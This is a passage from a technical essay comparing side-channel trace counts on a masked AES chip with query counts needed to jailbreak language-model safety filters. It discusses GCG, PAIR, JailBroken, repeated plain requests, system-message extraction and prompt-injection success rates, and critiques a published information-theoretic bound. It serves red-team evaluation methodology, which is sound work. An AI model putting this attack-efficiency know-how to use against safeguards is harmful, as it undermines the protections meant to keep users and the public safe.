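A small neural network failed when it had to learn the masking itself, but the same type of network produced the best result, 900 traces, when the researchers handled the masking and used the network only to read each part. This comparison is the closest the case comes to a direct test of design knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only fairly small networks, with at most three hidden layers, and that a larger one might succeed. They therefore challenged others to recover the key in a black-box attack with fewer than 2,000 traces and similar amounts of computing and practice.

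### Later attacks on the same program

In *Side Channel Analysis against the ANSSI’s protected AES implementation on ARM*, Masure and Strullu (2021) gave researchers a common set of traces, the ASCADv2 dataset, and presented deep-learning attacks on it. Their best attack learned the masks and the shuffling from labelled practice traces.

*Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) presents a network that works on raw traces, without an expert preparing them first. Marquet and Oswald write in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning in the Context of Masked AES Implementations* that the network's attack on ASCADv2 assumed full knowledge of the countermeasures while the network was being trained. An automatic attack can therefore still depend on someone having labelled the masks.

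Marquet and Oswald trained their own network without those labels, but they switched the shuffling off, selected the moments when the masks leak, and built the ⊕ and ⊗ operations into the network. This gave it the multiplication that the earlier network had failed to learn. Half of their training runs with the best design succeeded.

Other researchers used no practice device. Wu and colleagues noticed in the source code that the chip uses the same masks for all sixteen table lookups within an encryption. Two disguised values therefore match only when the real ones do, and comparing them reveals how the key bytes differ, which leaves 256 possible keys. Their attack is statistical, uses no neural network, and was also run with the shuffling switched off. Cristiani, Lecomte and colleagues (2022), in *Fit the Joint Moments*, used another statistical method, with equations that include the type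 of masking. Wu and colleagues report that this method took 100 million traces.

| Attack | Traces | What the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| Marquet and Oswald | 16 | Practice device, locations of the masks, type of masking; shuffling off |
| Masure and Strullu | 60 | Practice device with known masks and shuffling |
| *Generalized Power Attacks* | about 80 | Practice device with known masks and shuffling |
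| Wu and colleagues | about 70,000 | Source code; shuffling off |
| Cristiani and colleagues | 100 million | Type of masking |

A search for later attacks found none that clearly meets the challenge. The first three attacks in the table use far fewer than 2,000 traces but rely on a great deal of knowledge about the masking. The other two need no practice device but use well over 2,000 traces. Wu and colleagues estimate that a truly random shuffle would require about 120 times as many traces, which would bring their count to more than eight million. In *Scoop*, Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first non-worst-case attack on ASCADv2, using a new way of training networks against masking. That may be the closest attempt so far, but a non-worst-case attacker can still know a lot about the design.

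The counts also show that the 2020 evaluation had not found the minimum. Its best attacker had every advantage and needed 900 traces, or 2,000 without a key search. A year later, Masure and Strullu needed 60 with the same kind of knowledge. They used different traces, so the method may not explain all of the improvement, but a manufacturer who had promised that finding the key took at least 900 traces would have been wrong.

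Collecting 100 million traces at 35 a second would take 33 days. At that rate, an attacker with a practice device and known masks could collect 60 traces in under two seconds. The table doesn't show how much of that gap is due to design knowledge, because the attackers differ in several ways. A proper backwards evaluation would change one advantage at a time, on one set of traces.

### Credit for secrecy in Common Criteria

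Most chips on sale don't come with published source code. Many smart cards go through Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which an accredited laboratory tests the product and a government agency oversees the work. The laboratory attempts attacks and rates how hard they are. Azouaoui and colleagues explain that the rating for smart cards adds up scores for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the design that an attack requires, and for the attacker's access to the product and to specially prepared samples. The laboratory scores these factors once for finding the attack and again for repeating it.

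An attack that requires sensitive design information counts as harder, which can improve the product's rating. Suppose two manufacturers sell identical chips, but only one publishes its design. The same attack recovers the key from both chips with the same number of traces. The chip with the secret design can still receive the better rating, because an attacker would first have to obtain the design.

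Bronchain and Standaert say this favours "security by obscurity", since a manufacturer who publishes a design so that outsiders can check it may end up with a lower certification level. They also argue that secrecy keeps academic researchers from helping, because working out a closed design takes a long time and has little scientific value. Lawyers may well block publication of an attack on a certified product, even if the researchers warned the manufacturer first. As a result, outsiders can only guess how certified products combine their countermeasures.

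There is still a good case for the rating. It is meant to estimate how hard an attack would be in practice, and having to find out how a secret chip works makes an attack harder. Even when the design is secret, Common Criteria laboratories can talk to the manufacturer and use a confidential list of attack methods that industry experts keep up to date. Azouaoui and colleagues consider this approach considerably more rigorous than certification by leakage detection, although they doubt that any such list can guarantee that evaluators try the strongest attack.

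The critics accept that secrecy delays attacks. Bronchain and Standaert write that they could complete such a detailed analysis in the time researchers and evaluators have only because they knew the program. Hiding it would have delayed some attacks until the design was reverse-engineered. But an attacker has to do that only once, and anyone who learns the result can use it against every chip of the same type. In the published attacks on real devices that they review, reverse engineering was usually the slow part, and the side-channel attack that followed was simple.

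They conclude that ANSSI did not take too great a risk by publishing its code, though they expected some readers to think it had. The program's weakness came from the processor's low noise, so it would have existed even if the code had been secret. With a closed design, the agency might have had only the clean detection test to rely on.

The value of a delay depends on how long the product stays in use. A secret that takes two years to uncover may be enough for a card that expires after three, but it does little for a device that stays in a wall for twenty. Buyers can't distinguish these cases using a single rating that combines secrecy with physical resistance, but they could if the worst-case trace count were reported next to the estimated effort of learning the design.

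## Counting the queries needed to defeat a safety filter

A trace count means little without the attack and the definition of recovery behind it, and a query count depends on even more choices. If an attack pursues one goal and receives the replies *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, and the judge *J* returns 1 for a success, queries-to-success is

*T* = the smallest *t* for which *J*(*R*<sub>*t*</sub>) = 1.

The tester also needs a budget *B*, the number of queries after which to give up. If no reply has succeeded by then, the result is censored, and the tester knows only that *T* is greater than *B*.

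### What the tester has to specify

The goal is usually one forbidden request from a published list. Each goal has its own query count, so a single figure for a defence summarises a hundred or more counts that may differ widely.

An attack's success rate depends partly on its settings. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested one model with several reasonable versions of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to improve a prompt step by step. The versions succeeded on between 71 and 85 percent of goals, depending on details such as the conversation format and the numerical precision of the model's stored parameters. Without a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, the rate was 47 percent.

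What counts as a query is less obvious. With its usual settings, GCG runs for 500 steps, using about 256,000 runs of the model to test candidate prompts, and then generates a single reply. A tester could record this as one query, 500 or 256,000. An attacker who prepares the prompt on their own copy of the model sends only the finished version to the defended system, so that system receives one query. The preparation can be most of the work, as with a practice device in a side-channel attack, so the tester should report it separately.

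The tester also has to say whether a run ends at the first recorded success or continues to the end of the budget. A run that continues gives the right count only if the tester records when the first success came.

### Four summaries of the same test

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a small test that shows how the common summaries differ. The researchers ranked 30 published attacks by past success rate. For each of 100 forbidden requests, they tried the top five attacks in turn on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and stopped at the first success. They repeated the test with LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful content. They counted each run of one attack as one attempt.

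| | Without LlamaGuard | With LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 1 attempt | 36% | 3% |
| Success within 3 attempts | 69% | 19% |
| Success within 5 attempts | 77% | 19% |
| Median attempts | 2 | more than 5 |
| Mean attempts among successes | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Average, with each failure entered as 5 | 2.60 | 4.55 |

The paper reports the success rates and the last row, and the median and the mean among successes can be calculated from them. Without LlamaGuard, for example, the 100 goals took 260 attempts. The 23 failures took 115, leaving 145 for the 77 successes, a mean of 1.9.

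The success rates are the most direct summary, but they don't cover what happens after the fifth attempt. The median is the number of attempts within which the attack achieves half of the goals. It doesn't depend on how many attempts the hardest goals would have taken, so the tester can calculate it even if up to half of the runs fail. With LlamaGuard, 81 of the 100 runs failed, so the test gives only a lower limit for the median.

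The mean number of attempts among successes doesn't capture most of LlamaGuard's effect, because it excludes every goal the guard protected. The guard prevented three quarters of the successes, yet this mean rose by less than one attempt. The mean in the 2005 chip test had the same problem, because it excluded the five key bytes that the attack never found.

Counting each failed attack as the full budget keeps those goals in the average, but makes the result depend on the budget the researchers chose. With a budget of five attempts, no defence can score above 5. If the researchers had allowed 50 attempts and LlamaGuard had held out on the same 81 goals, its average would have been 41 instead of 4.55. The average is useful as a measure of how many attempts the test used per goal, and as a lower limit on the true average.

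Runs may also stop at different points, for example because the money runs out. Suppose a tester gives 50 goals ten queries each and another 50 goals a hundred. Ten goals in each group are achieved within ten queries, and ten more in the second group are achieved later. Dividing the 30 successes by the 100 goals gives 30 percent, but this is too low because the first group's runs stopped before any later successes could occur. Medical statisticians handle this problem by multiplying the shares that survive each stage. Here 80 percent of all goals remain unachieved after ten queries, and 30 of the 40 that continue, or 75 percent, remain unachieved after a hundred. The product is 60 percent, so the estimated success rate at a hundred queries is 40 percent. The method assumes that the tester's reason for stopping was unrelated to how close the attack was to succeeding.

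### Two defences that change places

The ranking of two defences can depend on the budget. Suppose defence A never yields on half of the requests and yields with a chance of 0.2 per try on the rest. Defence B yields with a chance of 0.05 per try on every request. If the tries are independent, the success rates after *k* tries are

A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>)  and  B: 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>.

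| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 1 try | 10% | 5% |
| Success within 10 tries | 45% | 40% |
| Success within 100 tries | 50% | 99% |
| Median tries | never reached | 14 |
| Mean among successes, budget of 100 | 5.0 | 19.4 |
| Average, with each failure entered as 100 | 52.5 | 19.9 |

B is safer against an attacker who makes up to 12 tries, and A is safer against one who makes more. B still looks safer at a hundred tries by the mean number of tries among successful attacks, even though B has by then failed on almost every request and A on only half. This happens because A's failures all come early and the mean leaves out the requests on which A resisted the attack.

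A developer choosing between them would want to know how persistent attackers are and which requests A protects against. A is much the better defence if it keeps blocking requests about weapons but eventually allows rude jokes. The reverse would be alarming, and the table doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A test may also be too small to detect the difference. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 42 to 58 percent. A test of that size could not reliably distinguish A from B at ten tries, but would show an obvious difference at a hundred.

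Real models show both patterns. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes a baseline that repeats each of 100 forbidden requests without disguising it. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Model | 5 queries | 15 queries | 36 queries | 80 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

Vicuna, an older open model, complied with nearly every request, while Meta's Llama 2 complied with a few and kept refusing the rest. The attack success rate on Llama 2 rose from 4 percent after five queries to 9 percent after 80. If all requests had been equally likely to succeed, it would have reached 48 percent. The difference suggests that repetition alone had almost no chance of working on most requests, which a test of only five queries would not have shown.

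The average chance per try can therefore be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average chance is 20 percent and more tries don't raise the success rate. If every request has a 20 percent chance, the average is the same, but almost all of them succeed at least once within 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they drew 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings of one model. The average chance stayed near 20 percent under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success varied widely.

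### Matching the budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates an underlying probability, so two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability. They compare a mismatch in budgets to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other, which would be an unfair comparison however large the trial was.

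For the comparison in which one method had 392 replies per goal and GCG, an older method, had one, they suggest giving GCG 392 as well. GCG had produced up to 500 candidate prompts on the way to its final one. Testing 392 of them and counting a goal as achieved if any worked would have made the budgets equal.

An elaborate attack can look much less impressive when plain requests get a similar number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, and the best of them reached 88 percent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other methods scored below 60 percent. The 83 percent is also far higher than the 9 percent for Llama 2 in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*,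 which used other requests and model settings, so even a test that only repeats plain requests needs a full description.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gave every method in a group the same number of queries. On Vicuna, repeating the plain request 80 times succeeded on 98 percent of goals, while the four attacks that use a language model to write their prompts succeeded on 70 to 91 percent with the same number of queries. On GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, plain repetition succeeded on 11 percent of goals and the four attacks on 34 to 87 percent. An attack's value therefore has to be measured against plain repetition on the same model.

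Beyer and colleagues allow two ways to make a comparison fair. The tester can fix the budget and compare success rates, or fix the success rate and compare the budgets needed to reach it. Traces-to-disclosure uses the second method, as does the closest published equivalent for language models.

### Compute to 50 percent risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues fix the success rate at 50 percent and ask how much computation an attack needs to reach it. They run the attack on many requests, increase the number of queries allowed, and stop at the first budget with which at least half of the runs succeed. "Compute to 50 percent risk" is the average computation per request up to that point. In their notation,

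*C*<sub>@0.5</sub> = min<sub>λ</sub> { *C̄*(λ) : *R̂*(λ) ≥ 0.5 },

where λ is the query budget, *R̂* the share of runs that have succeeded within it, and *C̄* the average computation. A run that succeeds early stops adding to the average.

They estimate computation as twice the number of the model's parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore performs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply.

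The study covers ten models and three attacks, with budgets of up to ten queries. GCG needs access to the model's internals. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure, and JailBroken picks from a fixed set of templates. The main results come from 200 harmful requests, which the researchers ran ten times with different random choices. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk, in trillions of operations, and shows in brackets the success rate within ten queries.

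| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Tulu 3, before further training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after the first stage | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

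Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, resisted PAIR better than the original but was much weaker against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that no person would write. A single robustness score for the model would not show both results.

The ranking of the two versions also reversed under PAIR, much like that of defences A and B. The original model was safer at first, but the safety-trained model became safer as the attacker used more computation. Under JailBroken, the computation needed to break the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. The model is therefore weaker against an attacker who cares only about cybercrime than its average suggests.

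Tulu 3, an open model with published training stages, was hardest to attack after its first stage, in which it learned from example answers. Later stages improved other abilities but made all three attacks easier.

### How far the compute figures can be trusted

"Not reached" means only that ten queries were not enough. Ten queries give GCG only ten steps, and it normally takes 500. The result for Qwen3-4B is therefore heavily censored, and the model might well have passed 50 percent with the usual 500 steps.

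The threshold can also exaggerate small differences. JailBroken succeeded on almost exactly half of the requests to Tulu 3 after its first stage, which gave the figure of 52.4 trillion operations. A slightly stricter judge might have scored the same replies below the threshold, and the result would have been "not reached". Partly for this reason, the researchers also report the risk gained per unit of computation. On that measure, PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG against the same model, although neither reached the threshold.

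Measuring an attack by its computation also mixes how well a model resists with how much computation the model takes to run. Among three Qwen2.5 models, the compute to 50 percent risk under GCG rose from 20 trillion operations for the smallest to 400 trillion for the largest. The success rate within ten queries fell from 99 to 73 percent, so the largest model resisted better. But GCG runs the target more than a hundred times at each step, and the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Much of the twentyfold increase would have appeared even if the attack had needed no extra steps.

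The attacks that need less computation have a different problem, because the figures include the judge's computation. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters that reads around 2,000 tokens for each verdict. By the paper's formula, judging a reply from the smallest Qwen2.5 model takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as producing it. Under JailBroken, each query therefore takes nearly the same amount of computation whichever model is the target, so the measure is nearly proportional to the number of queries.

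That judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is small by current standards and about the same size as several of the models it assesses. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that its errors limit the results. They also note that none of their attacks was adapted to a particular defence, and that adapted attacks would probably lower the figures. The counts are therefore far from worst-case in the sense used in the previous section.

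### Discounting late successes

Computation on an attacker's own machine is invisible to the company that runs the model, whereas every query reaches its servers and gives it a chance to notice. For this reason, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count queries to the defended model and reduce the credit for successes that needed many of them. For each request, the score is

*Z* = max{0, *S* − 0.2 × (*K*/*N*)²},

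where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of queries after the first, and *N* is the most that *K* could be. The average of these scores is the discounted success rate. An immediate success scores 1, and one that used the whole budget scores 0.8.

The chosen maximum discount of 20 percent is rather small. A defence that always fails on the last of 250 queries would still have a discounted attack success rate of 80 percent. The discount also depends on the share of the budget used, not on the number of queries, so two laboratories with different budgets could score a success on the same query differently. A success on the twentieth query loses 20 percent if the budget is 20 but only about 0.1 percent if it is 250.

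The published discounted success rates for PAIR also don't show when the successes came, which the metric was meant to capture. With a budget of 20 iterations, PAIR's success rates on three models were 17, 31 and 60 percent, and the discounted rates were 13.6, 24.8 and 48 percent. Each discounted rate is exactly 0.8 times the original, so the calculation counted every success as using the full budget. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments.

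For GCG, the discount depended on the step that produced the most promising prompt, so it did vary. It lowered the success rates by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Publishing the success rate at several budgets would give readers the same information without requiring them to accept a particular penalty.

### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers already do this in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Most of the figures are for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads.

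According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. If these are shares of the same set of goals, the median number of attempts needed for success is between ten and a hundred. This median roughly corresponds to a trace count, and readers cannot work it out from the single-attempt rate alone.

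The single-attempt success rate also predicts the ten-attempt rate better than the hundred-attempt rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts, close to the reported 33.6 percent, and 99 percent after a hundred, far above the reported 63 percent. Some goals must have been much harder than others, as with defence A.

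The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, separates results by setting and by whether extra safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that when the model used a graphical interface without the safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 percent without the safeguards and was still 57.1 percent with them.

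In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, which is another censored result. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. The difference between the two settings also shows that a query count describes a model in a particular setting, just as a trace count describes a chip on a particular test bench.

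Anthropic has since released several newer models. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in systems that act on a user's behalf. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### How judge errors limit the count

A judge's false alarms put a ceiling on the count a defence can achieve. Suppose a filter lets a harmful answer through with a chance of *p* per query. The judge recognises a share *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. The chance that a query produces a recorded success is then

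*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for success rates. If queries are independent, the average number needed is 1 divided by the success rate the formula gives. The table assumes a judge that recognises 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

| True chance per query | True average count | Measured average count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
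| 1% | 100 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 93 |
| 0 | no success | 100 |

The judge's errors nearly cancel out for the weakest filter. For the strong filters, almost every recorded success is a false alarm, because the judge mislabels 1 percent of harmless replies. At that error rate, a filter that fails once in a thousand queries looks much the same as one that never fails.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking at least a small sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, for example 100. That would reveal a bad judge, but the sample is too small for measuring high query counts. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless replies could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 replies without a mistake.

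Having a person check just the reply that ended each run is much less work, with only a few checks per goal. If that reply was a false alarm, the true count is still unknown, and the attack should continue from there. These checks don't find harmful answers that the judge missed. Random misses do limited damage, since a judge that detects 80 percent of harmful answers lengthens the average count by a quarter. A judge that never detects a certain kind of harm is worse, because the run will continue to the end of the budget and the defence will appear to have held.

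Judges' errors also vary with the model and the attack. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than 5 million replies and found that the attack success rates based on their verdicts differed by up to 25 percent for some attacks and 24 percent for some models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one model's style of safe reply for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. In attacks such as PAIR, the judge's verdict also helps decide the next query, so a different judge changes the attack as well as the score.

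### Borderline requests and partly harmful answers

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of harm, and some of the requests in common tests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the study of 17 jailbreak methods and found one asking how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

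A model that answers a harmless question on the first try gets a count of 1, even though its filter has not failed. These counts can badly distort the median. In the original study, Vicuna complied with 52 percent of the requests on the first plain try, so its median count would be 1 even if its filter never let through a dangerous request.

Answers can also be partly harmful. A tester who has recovered part of a key can calculate how much searching is left. Nobody can make the same calculation for a reply that gives half of a dangerous procedure, or all of it with a serious mistake, because how much the reply helps depends on what the reader already knows.

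Researchers have proposed graded scores to replace the yes-or-no verdict. Menon and Cheng mention one that rates how fully a reply complies, another that rates how useful its harmful information is, and a third that weights the severity of a harm by how likely someone is to carry it out. A graded score gives a different query count for each threshold. An attack might obtain a vague answer on the fourth query and a usable one on the sixtieth. A tester who reports only the first count will make the defence look fifteen times weaker than one who reports only the second. Publishing both counts, with the criteria for each, would at least show that the results depend on the threshold.

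Thresholds don't help when the harm is spread over several replies. An attacker might collect fragments that a judge would pass individually, then combine them. The test would record no success within the budget, even though the attacker had everything they wanted. A judge would have to assess the replies together to detect the success.

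## How much an attacker learns from each reply

Each count in the previous sections comes from a particular attack, and a better attack may lower it. Information theory can set a minimum that holds for every attack. This minimum is the amount of information the attacker needs divided by the most one observation can reveal.

### Measuring information in bits

A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. A secret with *K* equally likely values has log₂ *K* bits, so a 128-bit key has 128. The mutual information between a secret *S* and an observation *O* is the average amount by which the observation reduces the uncertainty:

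*I*(*S*; *O*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *O*),

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty beforehand and *H*(*S* | *O*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose someone flips a coin out of sight and announces the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The listener still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the announcement revealed 0.53 bits. On the smart card from the first section, the two averages differed by 5 units and single readings scattered by 10, so each trace revealed about 0.04 bits about the bit under attack.

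Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a minimum count. Suppose an attacker has to name one of *K* equally likely secrets and be wrong with probability at most *e*. If each observation reveals at most *I* bits, then *N* of them reveal at most *N* × *I*. An attacker who is right that often can have no more than 1 + *e* log₂ *K* bits of uncertainty left, with one bit for whether the guess is right and up to log₂ *K* bits for the secret in the cases where it is wrong. The observations have to supply the rest, so

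*N* ≥ ((1 − *e*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

For a 128-bit key, an error of 0.1 and traces that reveal 0.01 bits each, this gives (0.9 × 128 − 1) / 0.01 = 11,420 traces. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) calls such results algorithm-independent, because they hold for any method of analysing the same data. The bound also covers attackers who choose each query based on earlier replies, as long as *I* is the most that any query can reveal, whatever the attacker has already learned.

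### Minimum counts for chips

Chip researchers have used this bound for years. De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues derived a slightly sharper version in *Best Information is Most Successful* and showed that a designer can calculate it from the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) alone. If the noise is normally distributed, a trace reveals at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, where SNR is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. If the traces reveal nothing, the attacker's chance of guessing a key byte correctly stays at 1 in 256, however many traces they collect.

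They compared their predictions with real attacks on public traces from a chip running DES, a cipher with eight lookup tables that each use six bits of the key. For the first table, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.144, so a trace revealed at most 0.097 bits, and the simple bound gives about 60 traces for a 99 percent success rate. That is too low because later traces partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. A refined estimate that allows for this repetition gives 112 traces, and a correlation attack took 230. Over all eight tables, the correlation attack took 1.2 to 2.3 times the refined estimate, which is close for a prediction made without running any attack.

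Predictions are harder for protected chips. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) shows that these bounds can be very loose for chips that use masking, which splits a secret into parts. In *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, Duc, Faust and Standaert conjecture that, with enough noise, an attack on a masked chip needs roughly *c* / *I*<sup>*d*</sup> traces, where *d* is the number of parts, *I* is the number of bits a trace reveals about each part, and *c* depends on the success rate the attacker wants. With 0.01 bits per part, going from one part to two would multiply the count by a hundred. In *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, Béguinot and Rioul (2025) have since extended the approach to the key-search measures that certification laboratories use.

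### Bits leaked by a language model

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, October 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Besides the answer, some services return token probabilities, the probabilities the model gave to each word or part of a word, and some display the reasoning the model writes before it answers. When DeepSeek started showing its model's reasoning, Kaneko began to wonder whether this made attacks easier, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where both researchers work.

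The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to recover the developer's hidden system message, jailbreak the model, or recover articles that the researchers had made the model forget. The attacker saw the answer text alone, the text with token probabilities, the text with reasoning, or all three. Attacks on hidden messages and forgotten articles succeeded if they scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of text overlap. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation service to judge the jailbreaks. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

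An attack needed about a thousand queries when replies contained only the answer text, about a hundred when they included token probabilities, and a few dozen when they included visible reasoning.

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated the mutual information between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded, and plotted it against the number of queries on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means doubling the information halves the number of queries. For GCG and PAIR, which adapt to the replies, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. For a non-adaptive attack that kept paraphrasing the request, they were between −0.32 and 0.26.

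Part of the contrast between the near-perfect slopes and the paraphrasing attack's slope comes from how the comparison was set up. The paraphrasing attack ignores token probabilities, so revealing them could not have lowered its query count. The limit of 2,000 queries may also have flattened its slope, because attacks that reach the limit all get the same count however little the model reveals. The attacks also differ in method as well as adaptivity, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from learning from replies.

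### Testing the formula on a coin

Kaneko and Baldwin's main theorem gives a different minimum from Fano's bound. They state that every attacker, including a reply-adaptive one, needs at least

*N* ≥ log₂(1/*e*) / *I*

queries, whatever the secret is and however likely its values are beforehand. The size of the secret does not appear in the formula.

A fair coin flip is enough to test the formula. If one reply reveals the result with certainty, it carries one bit, and the attacker needs only one query. But for *e* = 0.01, the formula gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, or at least seven queries. The table compares the formula with the correct count in this case and three others.

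| Secret | Bits per query | Allowed error | Formula's minimum | Queries actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, which every reply reveals | 1 | 0.01 | 7 | 1 |
| Coin that lands heads 99% of the time, which every reply reveals | 0.08 | 0.01 | 83 | 0 |
| Fair coin, which one reply in a hundred reveals | 0.01 | 0.01 | 665 | 390 |
| 128-bit key | 0.01 | 0.1 | 333 | at least 11,420 |

With the biased coin, the attacker can guess "heads" without asking anything and be wrong only 1 percent of the time. With the third coin, 99 percent of replies reveal nothing, so the attacker has to keep asking, but the formula's minimum is still too high. For the 128-bit key, the formula gives a true minimum, 34 times lower than Fano's.

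The error comes near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly start from Fano's inequality, by which the information gained is at least the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains. They then observe that an attacker with an error of at most *e* has less than log₂(1/*e*) bits of uncertainty left, and conclude that the attacker must have gained at least log₂(1/*e*) bits. This doesn't follow, because it leaves out the initial uncertainty and treats an upper limit on what the attacker still doesn't know as a lower limit on what the attacker has learned. For the fair coin, the correct minimum is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, which one query provides.

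The proof also has a problem when attackers are reply-adaptive. It defines *I* as the most a query can reveal to someone who knows nothing yet, but a query can reveal much more to someone who has already learned something. For example, a system might tell its four-digit password to anyone who asks and give a long document to anyone who enters the password. A newcomer's guess has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the document, so on average it reveals little. An attacker who asks for the password first gets the whole document with the second query.

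The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same theorem and proof. Kaneko and Baldwin reworded an assumption about independence between queries, but this does not affect the faulty step. A search found no corrected version. MBZUAI's article repeated the formula in November 2025, and Cui, Yue and colleagues used it unchanged in *SPORE* in April 2026.

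MBZUAI suggests that services could use the formula to decide how many queries to allow and how much to disclose. But if the formula gives seven as the number of queries an attacker needs, a service that therefore allows six could still reveal a yes-or-no secret in its first reply.

### What survives

Kaneko and Baldwin correctly derive Fano's bound for a secret with *K* equally likely values, assuming the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. They then replace its numerator with log₂(1/*e*), which is valid only if *K* is large enough and makes the bound for a long secret much lower than it needs to be. The version that still contains *K* holds for long secrets and is the better one for engineers to use.

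Some counts also include log(1/*e*), for a sound reason. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) explains that when two possibilities are equally likely and each sample is weak evidence, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to log(1/*e*). The third coin in the table behaves this way. The rule holds only up to a constant factor, and it fails when a single sample can distinguish the two possibilities. *A Key to Success* (Guilley, Heuser and Rioul, 2016) studies the corresponding rate for chips, which is how fast an attack's success improves as traces accumulate. A count therefore has to cover both finding the secret and becoming sure of it. For a 128-bit key and an ordinary error rate, finding the key takes far more information than becoming sure of it.

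The measured relation between information and queries doesn't depend on the proof, so it also still holds. But those measurements cover information about whether the attack succeeded, which can't exceed one bit because the outcome is yes or no. They can't be used in the bound for a long secret. If a hidden system message has 500 bits of uncertainty and each reply reveals half a bit about it, Fano's bound requires about 900 queries for 90 percent success. An attacker who recovers the message in a few dozen queries must have learned much more than half a bit per reply about its text.

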